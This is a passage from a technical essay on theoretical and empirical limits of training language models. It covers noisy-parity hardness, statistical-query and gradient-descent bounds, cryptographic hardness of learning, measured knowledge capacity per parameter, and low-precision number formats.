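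One remedy is to pick 100 examples at random, assume that all their labels are clean, solve the equations and check the answer on other examples. The chance that 100 labels are all clean is about 1 in 38,000, so a computer can keep trying until it succeeds. With 1,000 switches, the chance that all the labels needed are clean falls to about 1 in 6 × 10^45, so repeated tries are no longer practical.

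Blum and colleagues found a better method, which adds far fewer examples together. For 100 switches, it could work like this:

- Divide the switches into five blocks of 20 and draw about five million examples.
- Sort the examples by the last block, which has about a million possible settings. Within each group, add one example to all the others. The last block cancels out, at the cost of one example per group.
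- Do the same for the next three blocks. About a million combinations remain, in which only the first block has any switches on.
- Look for a combination with only the first switch on, which turns up about 63 per cent of the time. Its label is a direct report on whether that switch works.

This combination is the sum of 16 examples instead of about 50, so its label is right 51.4 per cent of the time. A majority vote over tens of thousands of repetitions then gives the correct label. This takes more than 10^11 examples, although 83 are enough to determine the answer. In general, both the running time and the number of examples grow as 2 to a power proportional to n/log n, a modest improvement on the 2^n steps needed to test every parity.

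Nobody has found an algorithm with a better exponent. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) calls this a significant unresolved challenge, and proves that estimating how many switches work is as hard as finding them. When the learner knows that only k switches work, all proposed algorithms take about n^(ck) steps, where c is below 1. *A faster subquadratic algorithm for finding outlier correlations* (2015) gives c as a third of the matrix multiplication exponent, or about 0.79. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) states the usual conjecture that the exponent must grow in proportion to k.

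*Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) gives an algorithm for the harder task of certifying that no hidden parity fits the data, and its running time matches that of Blum and colleagues' algorithm.

There has been more progress on a related problem, where each example involves only k of the n bits and the hidden set can be any size. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (Mao, 2026) gives a tradeoff between examples and computation when the noise is high. With a running time of about n^D, the number of examples needed is proportional to n^(k/2)/D^(k/2−1). For k = 4, doubling D halves the number of examples but squares the running time.

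The related noisy k-XOR problem is easier when noise is low, and researchers are still finding better algorithms for it. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) gives an algorithm for noise rates that shrink as n grows. For k = 5 and a noise rate of n^(−0.7), it can distinguish such data from data with random labels using slightly more than n^1.9 examples, compared with n^2.2 before. If n is 1,000 and constants are ignored, that is about 500,000 examples instead of 4 million, while a learner with unlimited computation would need only 2,000. A standard heuristic for predicting hardness implied that fast algorithms would need about 32 million. Mao points out that theorists usually apply this heuristic only when the noise rate stays constant, so it hasn't strictly failed. Still, the new algorithm is a fairly simple extension of one from 2009, which suggests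 that some of the apparent hardness reflects how little people have searched for better algorithms.

### Learners that use only averages

A firmer result holds for learners that never combine individual examples. In the statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s, the learner can ask only for averages. It might ask how often the light is on when switches 3 and 8 are both on, and it receives an answer correct to within a tolerance τ. Estimating such an average from data takes about 1/τ² examples.

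The bound holds because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. The squares of a single query's correlations with all the parities therefore add up to at most one, which means that at most 1/τ² parities can change the answer by more than τ. For every other parity, the answer that would be correct for coin-toss labels is also within the allowed error, so it gives the learner no information that separates these parities.

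Each query rules out at most about 1/τ² candidates, where τ is the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.01, this is about 10,000 of the 1.7 × 10^13 candidates, so the learner needs about 1.7 billion queries. A smaller tolerance reduces the number of queries but requires more examples for each one, and the number of queries times the examples per query stays near the number of candidates.

This theorem doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. It doesn't apply to Gaussian elimination, which adds particular examples together, or to the method of Blum and colleagues, which they designed partly to show that some problems are learnable from noisy data but not from averages.

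### How far gradient descent falls under the bound

Gradient descent, which trains neural networks through small corrections, also relies on averages, since each correction is an average over a batch of examples. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that whether this makes gradient descent a statistical-query learner depends on the batch size b and the rounding error ρ in the averages.

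When the batch size b is well above log(n)/ρ², gradient descent can learn only what statistical queries can. When b is below 1/(8ρ), gradient descent can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples, including Gaussian elimination. If the computer rounds to the nearest thousandth (ρ = 0.001), the statistical-query limit applies to batches of more than several million examples and fails for batches of fewer than 125. The theory is incomplete for sizes in between.

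The imitation requires a network built so that its gradient steps carry out the other algorithm's computation. Ordinary networks stay much closer to the statistical-query limit. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained fifteen kinds of network on hidden parities with up to n = 30 switches, of which up to k = 4 worked. With a suitable learning rate, every kind solved every case within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of attempts. The number of steps grew as a power of n roughly proportional to k, as it does for the best statistical-query learners. The exponent increased on larger problems.

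In most runs, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of about a million runs did, so the networks weren't guessing at random. Barak and colleagues showed that the average correction is slightly larger for the weights of working switches than for the others. This difference builds up long before it affects accuracy.

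Edelman and colleagues turned the statistical-query bound into a tradeoff between resources. For a network with r parameters that trains for T steps, with gradients as precise as m examples allow, the product r × T × m must be at least a fixed fraction of the number of candidates. With 100 switches, ten of them working, the product must be at least about 4 × 10^12, ignoring logarithmic factors, for training to succeed at least half the time. A network with a million parameters and 10,000 examples therefore needs at least 430 steps. Developers can also accept a lower chance of success and run the training many times.

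They tested the trade-off between network width and data in about 200,000 training runs, with networks of 10 to 100,000 neurons and datasets of 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded with less data. A few neurons happen to start with random weights that favour some of the working switches, so they need fewer examples to find the rest, and a wider network has more of these neurons. Starting each neuron with nonzero weights on only two inputs also helped.

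Barak and colleagues found that extra width soon stopped speeding up training, but they gave their networks an unlimited stream of new examples. Width seems to matter more when data are limited. Edelman and colleagues then tried the same changes on 16 real tabular datasets. Wide networks usually did better, and on some tasks they beat well-tuned random forests, a standard method for such data.

### How many steps a gradient method needs

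Gradient methods also face an unconditional limit on problems that have no hidden set to find. Suppose the loss, as a function of the parameters, is a bowl that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. The condition number κ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. Steps must be short enough not to overshoot in the steep directions, so progress in the shallow directions is slow.

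On a bowl-shaped function with condition number κ, plain gradient descent takes a number of steps proportional to κ. Nesterov's accelerated method, from 1983, also uses the direction of earlier steps and needs a number proportional to √κ. Nemirovski and Yudin proved that no method that relies on gradients alone can improve on the √κ rate for every such function. When κ is 10,000, the two methods take on the order of 10,000 and 100 steps.

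The square root comes from a fact about polynomials. After t steps, the error that remains in a direction with curvature c is the original error times p(c), where p is a polynomial of degree t that equals 1 at zero. The best choice for a whole range of curvatures is a Chebyshev polynomial, which multiplies the error by at most about

2 × ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))^t

At κ = 10,000, reducing the error a thousandfold takes about 380 steps, compared with about 35,000 for plain gradient descent.

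Methods that measure the curvature can avoid the limit, and on a perfect bowl they need only one step. But a full description of the curvature has one entry for each pair of parameters, or about 5 × 10^21 for a model of Chinchilla's size. Developers can lower the effective condition number with approximations that take less computation. The loss of a real network also isn't a perfect bowl, so the square-root rule is only a rough guide to language models.

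### Hardness from cryptography

The bounds so far apply to particular kinds of learner. To argue that no algorithm can learn a problem quickly, theorists use cryptography. In a public-key cipher, anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can read it. An attacker can encrypt random bits and pair the results with the original bits to make a labelled training set of any size. A fast learner that predicted the bits in new messages noticeably better than chance would break the cipher. Decryption with the key is a fairly simple computation, so if the cipher is secure, some simple functions are hard to learn.

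*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) credits this argument to Kearns and Valiant, who relied on assumptions about problems such as factoring large numbers. The survey also covers a related argument from pseudorandom functions. A short key determines each of these functions, but they look random to anyone without the key. With a 128-bit key, about 128 bits of output are enough in principle to identify the function, but if the function is secure, no fast learner can predict it.

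In these results, the learner may produce any predictor that runs fast enough. Requiring the predictor to have a particular form can make learning hard for other reasons. Abbe and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best parameters for a network with just two hidden neurons is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

Later results apply to small neural networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes functions that check whether a point passes all of several linear tests, which a network with one hidden layer can compute. For any constant ε above zero, learning such functions with n inputs and n^ε tests is hard if certain lattice problems are hard. These problems involve finding short distances between points of a regular grid in many dimensions. With 10,000 inputs and ε = 0.25, that is only ten tests. However, the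 theorem concerns how the required computation grows with n, so it doesn't give the amount needed at that size.

Many current results assume that Learning with Errors is hard. This problem resembles noisy parity, but it uses arithmetic modulo a larger number and adds a small random error to each label. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (2025) calls the evidence for its hardness strong, because a fast solution would give a fast quantum algorithm for the worst cases of lattice problems. However, its hardness depends on the size of the errors and the number of equations, and *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples* (2026) gives subexponential-time algorithms for some versions.

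*Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) makes a similar assumption about noisy parity. It assumes that, once the number of bits is large enough, no randomised algorithm whose running time is polynomial in that number recovers the hidden parity with a constant chance of success. This rules out polynomial-time algorithms but doesn't give a minimum running time for a problem with, say, 500 bits.

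Proving such assumptions is beyond current mathematics. If P equalled NP, computers could quickly find every solution they can quickly check. A learner could then quickly find a small program that fits its data, and by the counting argument that program would usually predict well. An unconditional proof that some quickly computable function is hard to learn would therefore prove that P and NP differ. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) relies on a weaker assumption than cryptography needs. It derives the hardness of learning from NP-hard problems by limiting the number of examples as well as the running time.

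### Ways round the hardness

All these results depend on the data the learner sees, and small changes to that data can remove the difficulty. Suppose each noiseless example also includes the running parity after each working switch. The first value is the setting of one working switch, so the learner can identify that switch by finding which of 100 columns matches the value. The change from each value to the next identifies another switch in the same way. The learner therefore does ten searches through 100 columns instead of one search through 1.7 × 10^13 sets.

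*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves a version of this for a one-layer transformer. The model can learn the task in a single gradient update if its training data includes the intermediate parities, but without them any gradient method of limited precision needs a large number of steps.

*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) goes further by removing the worked steps. A simplified transformer first learns to write out the steps, and training then drops them one at a time until the network gives the parity directly. This function would have been hard to learn from final answers alone. In related experiments, training on a mixture of long and short versions worked without a fixed schedule.

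Worked steps can also help with functions that are cryptographically hard to learn from final answers alone. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) gives the example of functions that apply a linear rule repeatedly, which can become easy to learn when the steps are written in one consistent style. The analysis is more complicated when several teachers write the steps in different styles. In every case, someone who can already do the task has to supply the steps.

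Presenting easier examples first has a similar effect. If the learner first sees a bulb with one working switch, then one with that switch and a second, and so on, it only has to find one new switch at a time. Edelman and colleagues cite evidence from 2023 that the training time for such functions depends on the largest number of new inputs a network has to discover at once.

A learner that can choose its own examples needs even less help. It can turn on one switch at a time and see whether the light comes on, which takes 100 tries. With 10 per cent noise, it can repeat each try 21 times and take the majority. This takes 2,100 tries and leaves about a 1 in 7,000 chance of any mistake, assuming the noise is independent each time. Choosing examples doesn't help with pseudorandom functions, because cryptographers design these functions to resist an attacker who chooses the inputs.

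The distribution of examples alone can also make learning easier. If each switch is on only 10 per cent of the time instead of half the time, simple averages are enough to identify the working switches. Turning a working switch on raises the chance that the light is on from about 43 to 57 per cent, while the other switches make no difference, so a few thousand examples are enough to find all ten. *ID3 Learns Juntas for Smoothed Product Distributions* (2019) proves that a standard decision-tree algorithm learns parities of about log n bits under every distribution that isn't too close to uniform.

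### What hardness limits in practice

If modern cryptography is secure, no fast algorithm can learn every pattern that a fast program could produce. Abbe and colleagues make this point against the idea that gradient descent on a large enough network could learn anything computable in a reasonable time. The same limit rules out a fast substitute for Solomonoff's ideal learner. The output of a secure pseudorandom generator comes from a short, fast program, so Solomonoff's learner would eventually predict it almost perfectly, but no fast learner would do noticeably better than chance.

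Language and most other natural data are probably not like this, because partial knowledge usually improves prediction. A model that knows some grammar predicts text better than one that knows none. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the cryptographic theorems show only that some restriction on the data is necessary, not that practical networks are unlearnable. Barak and colleagues leave open how many practical tasks, in areas such as writing programs, contain searches like hidden parity. Until this is known, the theory gives no figure for the minimum FLOP needed to train a language model.

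A similar difficulty seems to arise in practice with arithmetic. Tsilivis and colleagues report that multiplication is very hard for transformers to learn from questions and answers alone, but that a 2024 method succeeded by training on worked steps and then gradually removing them. Attempts to do the same for more sophisticated reasoning have had mixed results.

Removing the steps can also reduce accuracy. Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers to keep a running count that returns to zero at a fixed number, as a clock does. As training removed more of the intermediate counts, accuracy fell on inputs drawn from a different distribution. The networks seem to have learned shortcuts that worked mainly on the training distribution. A model that keeps writing out its steps can avoid this loss, but it uses more computation on every answer.

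## How much knowledge one parameter can hold

A model has to store whatever it learns from its training text in its parameters, so their number limits how much it can know, however much compute goes into training. In experiments, language models have stored between about 0.8 and 3.6 bits of information per parameter, although each parameter usually takes up 16 bits. The limit matters most for facts that a model can't work out from anything else.

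### The counting bound

A parameter with b bits can take at most 2^b values, so P parameters have at most 2^(Pb) possible settings. Suppose a model must answer N unrelated questions, each with T equally likely answers. There are T^N possible sets of answers, and to be correct whichever set is the right one, the model needs a different setting for each. Pb must therefore be at least N log2 T. This holds for every architecture and training method, provided the designer has not built the answers into the program.

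A model that is only partly right stores fewer bits than a perfect one. Identifying the right answer among 200 equally likely ones takes 7.6 bits, so a model with an average log loss of 1 bit has stored 6.6 bits per question.

Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, can hold about 1.1 trillion bits. Its training text had 1.4 trillion tokens, and according to the corrected scaling law, about 2.6 bits of each token were unpredictable. The unpredictable part of the text therefore came to about 3.7 trillion bits, so Chinchilla could not have memorised all of its training text even if it had used every bit of its parameters.

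### A single threshold unit

The counting bound doesn't show how much of this space a network can use. The oldest result is for the threshold unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a unit with d weights can reproduce exactly half of the possible labellings of 2d random points. The share it can reproduce falls sharply around 2d points. With 1,000 weights, the unit can fit almost all labellings of 1,800 points, but only about one in 100,000 labellings of 2,200 points.

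Each label is one bit, so the capacity is 2 bits per weight. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, credit this result to Cover and to Elizabeth Gardner's 1988 work. The capacity is twice the unit's VC dimension because capacity only requires the unit to fit a typical labelling rather than every labelling.

Cover's weights are real numbers with unlimited digits, so the counting bound doesn't limit how much they can hold. They still hold only 2 bits each, because the extra digits add little to what a threshold unit can compute.

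### Measurements on language models

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many invented facts a transformer can learn. They generated short biographies of millions of made-up people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. One person's attributes contain about 47.6 bits. The model also has to learn which names exist, which adds 4 bits per person when 10 million people are drawn from 160 million possible names. The whole population therefore contains about 516 million bits.

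They trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters and measured the loss only on the words that carried facts. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models held at least 2 bits per parameter, and none held more than 2.3. Models learned a dataset almost perfectly if it required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, so about 290 million parameters are enough for the 10 million people. The result hardly changed with the number of attributes or the length of the answers. It also held when they removed the feed-forward layers, where many researchers think transformers store facts, and when they rounded the trained parameters to 8 bits.

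Training with only 100 exposures to each fact reduced the capacity to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven of every eight tokens were junk, the capacity for useful facts was 20 times lower than without junk after 100 exposures, but only 1.3 times lower after 1,000. Putting a special marker in front of useful passages, much as a web address might identify an encyclopaedia, cut the loss at 100 exposures from twentyfold to twofold. Models trained on ordinary web pages probably store rare facts much less efficiently than 2 bits per parameter.

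Morris and colleagues used random strings instead of facts. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits and had no pattern to learn. They measured how much a model had stored about a string as 704 minus the number of bits needed to encode it using the model's predictions, and added more strings until the total stopped rising. Models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training in 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic raised the average by only 9 per cent, from 3.51 to 3.83. The team treats its figures as lower bounds, since gradient descent may not find the best parameter values.

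The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If each parameter holds 3.6 bits, the model can hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token, so it must have stored mostly what many passages have in common.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, got a much lower figure of about 0.785 bits per parameter. They study grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it does well on new ones. They measured capacity by training two-layer transformers to memorize random labels for short inputs.

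### Why the measurements differ

Training time probably explains part of the difference. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 strings in each. About 36,000 strings are enough to fill one of their models with 6.9 million parameters, so that model would see each string about 57,000 times. The biographies appeared at most 1,000 times each. Song and Ye found that the time needed to memorise a dataset grows exponentially with the share of the model's capacity it takes up. By their formula, a dataset that fills a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes, and one that fills half takes about 3,100. A model trained for a limited number of passes will therefore store much less than its capacity.

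The studies also differ in what they count. In a random string, every token after the start counts towards the total. In the labelling task, a model has to recognise each input before it can give the label, but only the label counts, which is about 7 bits. Model design may also matter, because Song and Ye's transformers have gated feed-forward layers, which Allen-Zhu and Li found reduced capacity by a factor of about 1.3 when training was short. The three studies used different tasks and training budgets, so how much each cause contributes is a guess.

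### Does the need for parameters grow only with the logarithm?

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, reported in October 2026 what looks like a far greater capacity. They trained small transformers on random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and searched for the smallest width at which a model could recall every fact. The width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. As the number of facts N rose from 45 to 49,920, the necessary width d rose only from about 3 to 19, and it closely followed the formula

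d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

Power laws and a straight line fitted the data significantly worse than an exponential. The team concludes that capacity grows exponentially with width and that language models may be able to hold much more knowledge than earlier experiments suggested.

The counting bound provides a check. The largest dataset has 16,640 possible answers to each question, so each answer takes about 14 bits and all 49,920 take about 700,000 bits. A one-layer model of width 19 has 4,617 parameters in its attention and feed-forward layers. If those parameters stored the whole dataset, each would have to hold about 152 bits, which is more than a 16-bit or even a 32-bit number can hold.

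The other parameters are in the embedding table, which has a row of d numbers for every token in the vocabulary. In this experiment every entity has its own token, so the table grows in proportion to the number of facts. For the largest dataset, it has about 316,000 parameters, 99 per cent of the model's total. Basareh's team gives the ratio with and without the table.

| Facts | Smallest width | Bits per parameter without the table | Bits per parameter with the table |
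|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 151.6 | 2.18 |

With the table included, capacity levels off near 2.2 bits per parameter, close to the result from the biographies. A constant capacity also explains why the required width grows with the logarithm of n, the number of entities. Each entity is the subject of three facts, and each fact names one of n entities, which takes log2 n bits. For n = 16,640, each row of the table must therefore hold 42 bits. At 2.2 bits per parameter, that takes 19 parameters, which matches the measured width.

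The team also kept the number of facts at 9,216 while cutting the vocabulary 48-fold, using fewer entities and more relations between them. The necessary width rose from 6 to about 45. The published widths imply between 1.8 and 2.2 bits per parameter throughout. Knowledge that no longer fits in the table moves into the other layers, and the total stays about the same.

Two of their other results suggest that 2.2 bits per parameter is not the maximum. When the search tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, models needed far greater widths, so measured capacity depends partly on how much effort goes into training. OLMo-3, a newer design, recalled 6,240 facts at a width of 6, while the older GPT-2 design needed a width of 14. That is about 2.7 bits per parameter if OLMo-3 uses separate tables for input and output, and 5.3 if it uses a single one. Both figures are well within the counting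 bound.

### The square-root theorems

A transformer can memorise N labels with far fewer than N parameters. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) proves that the minimum number needed is proportional to √N, apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and constants, a million one-bit labels would need only about a thousand parameters.

This doesn't conflict with the counting bound, because each of those parameters needs about √N bits. A thousand parameters of a thousand bits each make a million bits, the minimum for a million labels. The construction uses a very narrow, very deep network. Roughly, it packs many labels into the digits of a single number, and successive layers read them off a few at a time. The lower limit on the parameter count comes from the VC dimension, which for such networks grows no faster than the square of that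 count.

With ordinary 16-bit parameters, the counting bound requires at least 62,500 of them for the same million labels, so the square-root saving is out of reach. The square-root result also shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training can find them, and it requires inputs that are clearly distinct from one another. Kajitsuka and Sato cite a 1997 proof that without this condition a network needs at least (N − 1)/2 parameters, and they note that an embedding table makes the number of parameters depend on the size of the vocabulary. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) proves that for some sets of N sentences a transformer needs on the order of N parameters, whether or not it writes out intermediate steps.

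### What it costs to store a fact

The number of exposures affects training compute as well as capacity. In the earlier example of a billion unrelated facts of 20 tokens each, suppose each fact contains 23 bits, like a random telephone number. A model that stores 1 bit per parameter needs 23 billion parameters, and seeing each fact 100 times requires 2 trillion training tokens. By the 6ND rule, training takes about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. With 1,000 exposures, the model can be half the size but reads ten times as many tokens, so training takes about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

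An ideal learner that filled all 16 bits of each parameter after reading each fact once would need 1.4 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, which comes to 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP. Of the two realistic plans, even the one that uses less compute needs about 1,600 times more. No known algorithm comes close to the ideal, but the counting bound doesn't rule one out.

The 6ND rule isn't a limit here either, because a model doesn't have to use all its parameters on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Allen-Zhu and Li tested one with 32 of these sub-networks, which used 8.8 per cent of its parameters on each token. An ordinary model with the same total number of parameters could store only 1.3 times as much. If training compute depends on the parameters in use, a mixture-of-experts model could store the same facts for about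 a ninth of the compute.

### The Densing Law and rare facts

According to the Densing Law, which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2024, the ability a model gets from each parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. At that rate, a new model could match one ten times its size released just under a year earlier.

The factual knowledge stored per parameter could not keep doubling every three and a half months for long. Going from 2 bits per parameter to 16 takes only three doublings, or ten and a half months, after which the counting bound would rule out any further gain in 16-bit models. Models whose memory was mostly empty or full of junk at the start would have more room to improve.

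Li (2026) tested whether rare-fact recall follows the law in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty, such as the year in which a little-known museum opened or the speciality of a computer scientist with few citations. Li removed questions that a model could answer by reasoning, and 89 more whose wording was ambiguous. He then ran the test on 93 models with public weights, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The score rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in scores. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number used at a time, as expected if facts are spread over all the parameters.

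Li fitted the scores of 100 open-weight models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, to their size and release date. At a fixed size, the score rose by 0.0013 a month on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033. It would have risen by 0.0129 a month if each parameter had doubled its factual capacity every 3.5 months. Over the whole period, the gain was about 4 percentage points, compared with the 42 expected at that doubling rate.

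The result is strong evidence against a 3.5-month doubling for rare facts, but it does not rule out slower progress. The top of the interval would mean factual capacity doubles about every 14 months, and the central estimate about every three years. The models come in families that share data and methods, so they are not 100 independent observations, and the quoted significance (p < 10^−15) is probably too strong.

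Li used six models of increasing size to sort the questions by difficulty, and dropped the questions, about 15 per cent, that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one did not. The remaining questions are bound to favour larger models, which makes the link with model size look tighter than it is.

Refusals worry me more, because the score gives no credit for declining to answer and doesn't penalize wrong guesses. A model that refuses when unsure therefore scores lower than one that guesses, even if both store the same knowledge. Li's method estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 has about 890 billion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 about 240 billion. He attributes the drop to more frequent refusals, not a smaller model. If newer open-weight models also refuse more often, the flat trend could hide a real improvement.

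A flat trend could also reflect developers' choice of training data. A developer who wants a small model to reason well may train it on textbooks and worked problems, which contain few obscure facts. Because the test measures only what models stored between 2023 and 2026, it can't show how much they could have stored.

### Skills that compress and facts that do not

Li explains the contrast by dividing knowledge into procedures and facts. A better design or training method can fit procedures, such as reasoning or following instructions, into fewer parameters. A fact such as the year a student contest began has to be stored. Background knowledge narrows it down, perhaps to 500 plausible years, but the remaining 9 bits cannot be compressed.

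Small experiments support this distinction. Song and Ye trained networks on division in modular arithmetic, where the answers follow a rule. For several of the problem sizes, the smallest networks that solved new examples had slightly fewer parameters than they would have needed to memorise the training answers. Basareh and colleagues tested facts with some structure, such as symmetric relations, in which "A is B's sibling" implies "B is A's sibling". Above a few hundred facts, networks could be narrower for these than for random facts, because half of them follow from the other half. This advantage appeared only after thorough tuning.

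Skills and facts are harder to separate outside the laboratory. A doctor's skill at diagnosis depends on knowing thousands of particular drugs and diseases, and a programmer's skill depends on remembering the behavior of many software libraries. If much of expert ability consists of knowing such details, the counting bound limits skills too. Neither Li's test nor the toy experiments show how large that share is.

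The amount of widely useful knowledge may be modest, however. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain about 20 billion words but less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit into 7 billion parameters at 2 bits each. That is 0.7 bits per word. Storing the exact wording would take around 4 bits per word, so the estimate assumes that a model can store the facts without it. This is a rough guess, but even if it is ten times too low, a model the size of Chinchilla could hold that much knowledge.

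### Looking facts up

A model doesn't have to store a fact that it can look up. The text of English Wikipedia fits on a memory card, and a model that can search it needs only enough knowledge to write the right query and interpret the result. Li cites 2023 work by Mallen and colleagues, who found that for less popular facts, retrieval succeeds where a model's own memory fails. The counting bound therefore limits how much a model can recall unaided, but we can infer little from it about how well a small model with a search tool could do.

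Looking things up also takes compute, because the model has to process the retrieved text every time. Reading a passage of 1,000 tokens takes a model with 11.5 billion parameters about 2.3 × 10^13 FLOP. In the example of a billion facts, training that model with 1,000 exposures takes about 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP per fact, the equivalent of about 60 lookups. With 100 exposures and a model twice the size, storing a fact takes about as much compute as six lookups. It therefore makes sense to store facts that come up often and search for the rest. A model also can't search for a connection that nothing prompts it to look for, such as a link between two results in fields that rarely cite each other. To find that link, it would need to have both results stored already.

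## How few bits each parameter needs

Language models store far less information in each parameter than the 16 bits it usually takes up. Quantisation, which means storing a network's numbers or computing with them in fewer bits, can close part of this gap. It makes models smaller and each operation use fewer resources, but starting from 16 bits it can save little more than a factor of ten.

### Number formats

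A 32-bit floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. One bit gives the sign, 8 bits give the exponent, which sets the number's size, and 23 bits give its digits. The 16-bit format BF16, in which Meta trained Llama 3, keeps the 8 exponent bits but only 7 bits for digits, so it covers the same range with two or three significant decimal digits instead of about seven. The usual 4-bit format has two exponent bits and one digit bit, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

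Such a short list works because the weights in each small block share a scale. If the largest weight in a block is 0.9 and the scale is 0.15, the computer stores that weight as 6. A weight of −0.31 in the same block is −2.07 on that scale, which rounds to −2 and comes back as −0.30. A weight of 0.05 is stored as 0.5 and comes back as 0.075. Storing one 16-bit scale for every 64 weights adds 0.25 bits per weight.

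Three-valued weights can only be −1, 0 or 1 times the scale, so each carries log2 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Five of them have 243 possible combinations, so they fit into 8 bits. *1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that software usually uses 2 bits for each weight anyway, because unpacking a denser form is slow.

### Rounding after training and during it

Rounding the weights of a finished model takes the least compute of any method, but the model hasn't been trained to tolerate the rounding errors.

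In quantisation-aware training, the model makes its predictions with rounded weights, while the training program keeps a precise copy of the weights and applies every correction to that copy. The copy is needed because corrections are tiny. If the allowed values are 0.15 apart, a correction of 0.0001 is lost in rounding, but a thousand such corrections to the copy can move the weight to the next value. The resulting model is small, but training it takes no less computation because the multiplications still run at high precision.

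Low-precision training also rounds the activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes as it processes text) and usually the numbers used to compute corrections. The multiplications then take less compute if the chip supports the format. Training still keeps a precise copy of the weights. For example, the training run in *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) used 4-bit numbers for most of its large multiplications but kept the model's weights in 16 bits and the master copy in 32.

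### Low precision as a loss of parameters

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, gave the first systematic account of how precision interacts with model size and data. They trained 465 language models at 3 to 16 bits, most with 30 to 220 million parameters, on up to 26 billion tokens. Low precision raised the loss about as much as removing parameters would have. When the weights, the activations and the values stored for attention all have P bits, a model with N parameters behaves like one with

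N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))^3

parameters, where γ is a fitted constant. The expression is cubed because the three kinds of number each cause a separate loss, and the losses multiply.

Kumar and colleagues assume that the compute a multiplication takes is proportional to its precision in bits. The best precision is then about 1.9γ, which gives the most effective parameters per bit. They put it at 7 to 8 bits, so γ must be about 4. The table shows what the law implies with that value.

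| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Effective compute for the same cost, relative to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1.00 |
| 8 | 65% | 1.37 |
| 4 | 25% | 1.07 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.83 |

At 4 bits, a model has to be about four times larger to make up for the rounding, so the team doubted that developers would gain by going lower. Even the best precision improves on 16 bits only as much as 37 per cent more compute would.

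They also found that rounding a model's weights after training does damage that grows roughly as a power of the number of training tokens per parameter, and exponentially as the number of bits falls. Chinchilla had 20 tokens per parameter, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had nearly 2,000. Past a certain point, more training makes the rounded model worse, though at 8 bits reaching that point would take an unrealistic amount of data. For models with far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, the damage becomes noticeable at about 5 bits and dominates below that. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training stores more information in each weight, so the same rounding error destroys more of it. Training at low precision makes models more robust to later rounding.

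The figure of 7 to 8 bits was always provisional because the experiments used simple integer formats and one network design, and rounded only the numbers used for prediction, not those used to compute corrections.

### Large models at 8 and 4 bits

Developers have since trained much larger models at low precision. DeepSeek trained its V3 model partly in 8-bit arithmetic (Reddi, *MLSYS·IM*, 2026). Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in its own 4-bit format, and the loss stayed close to that of an 8-bit version (*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, 2025).

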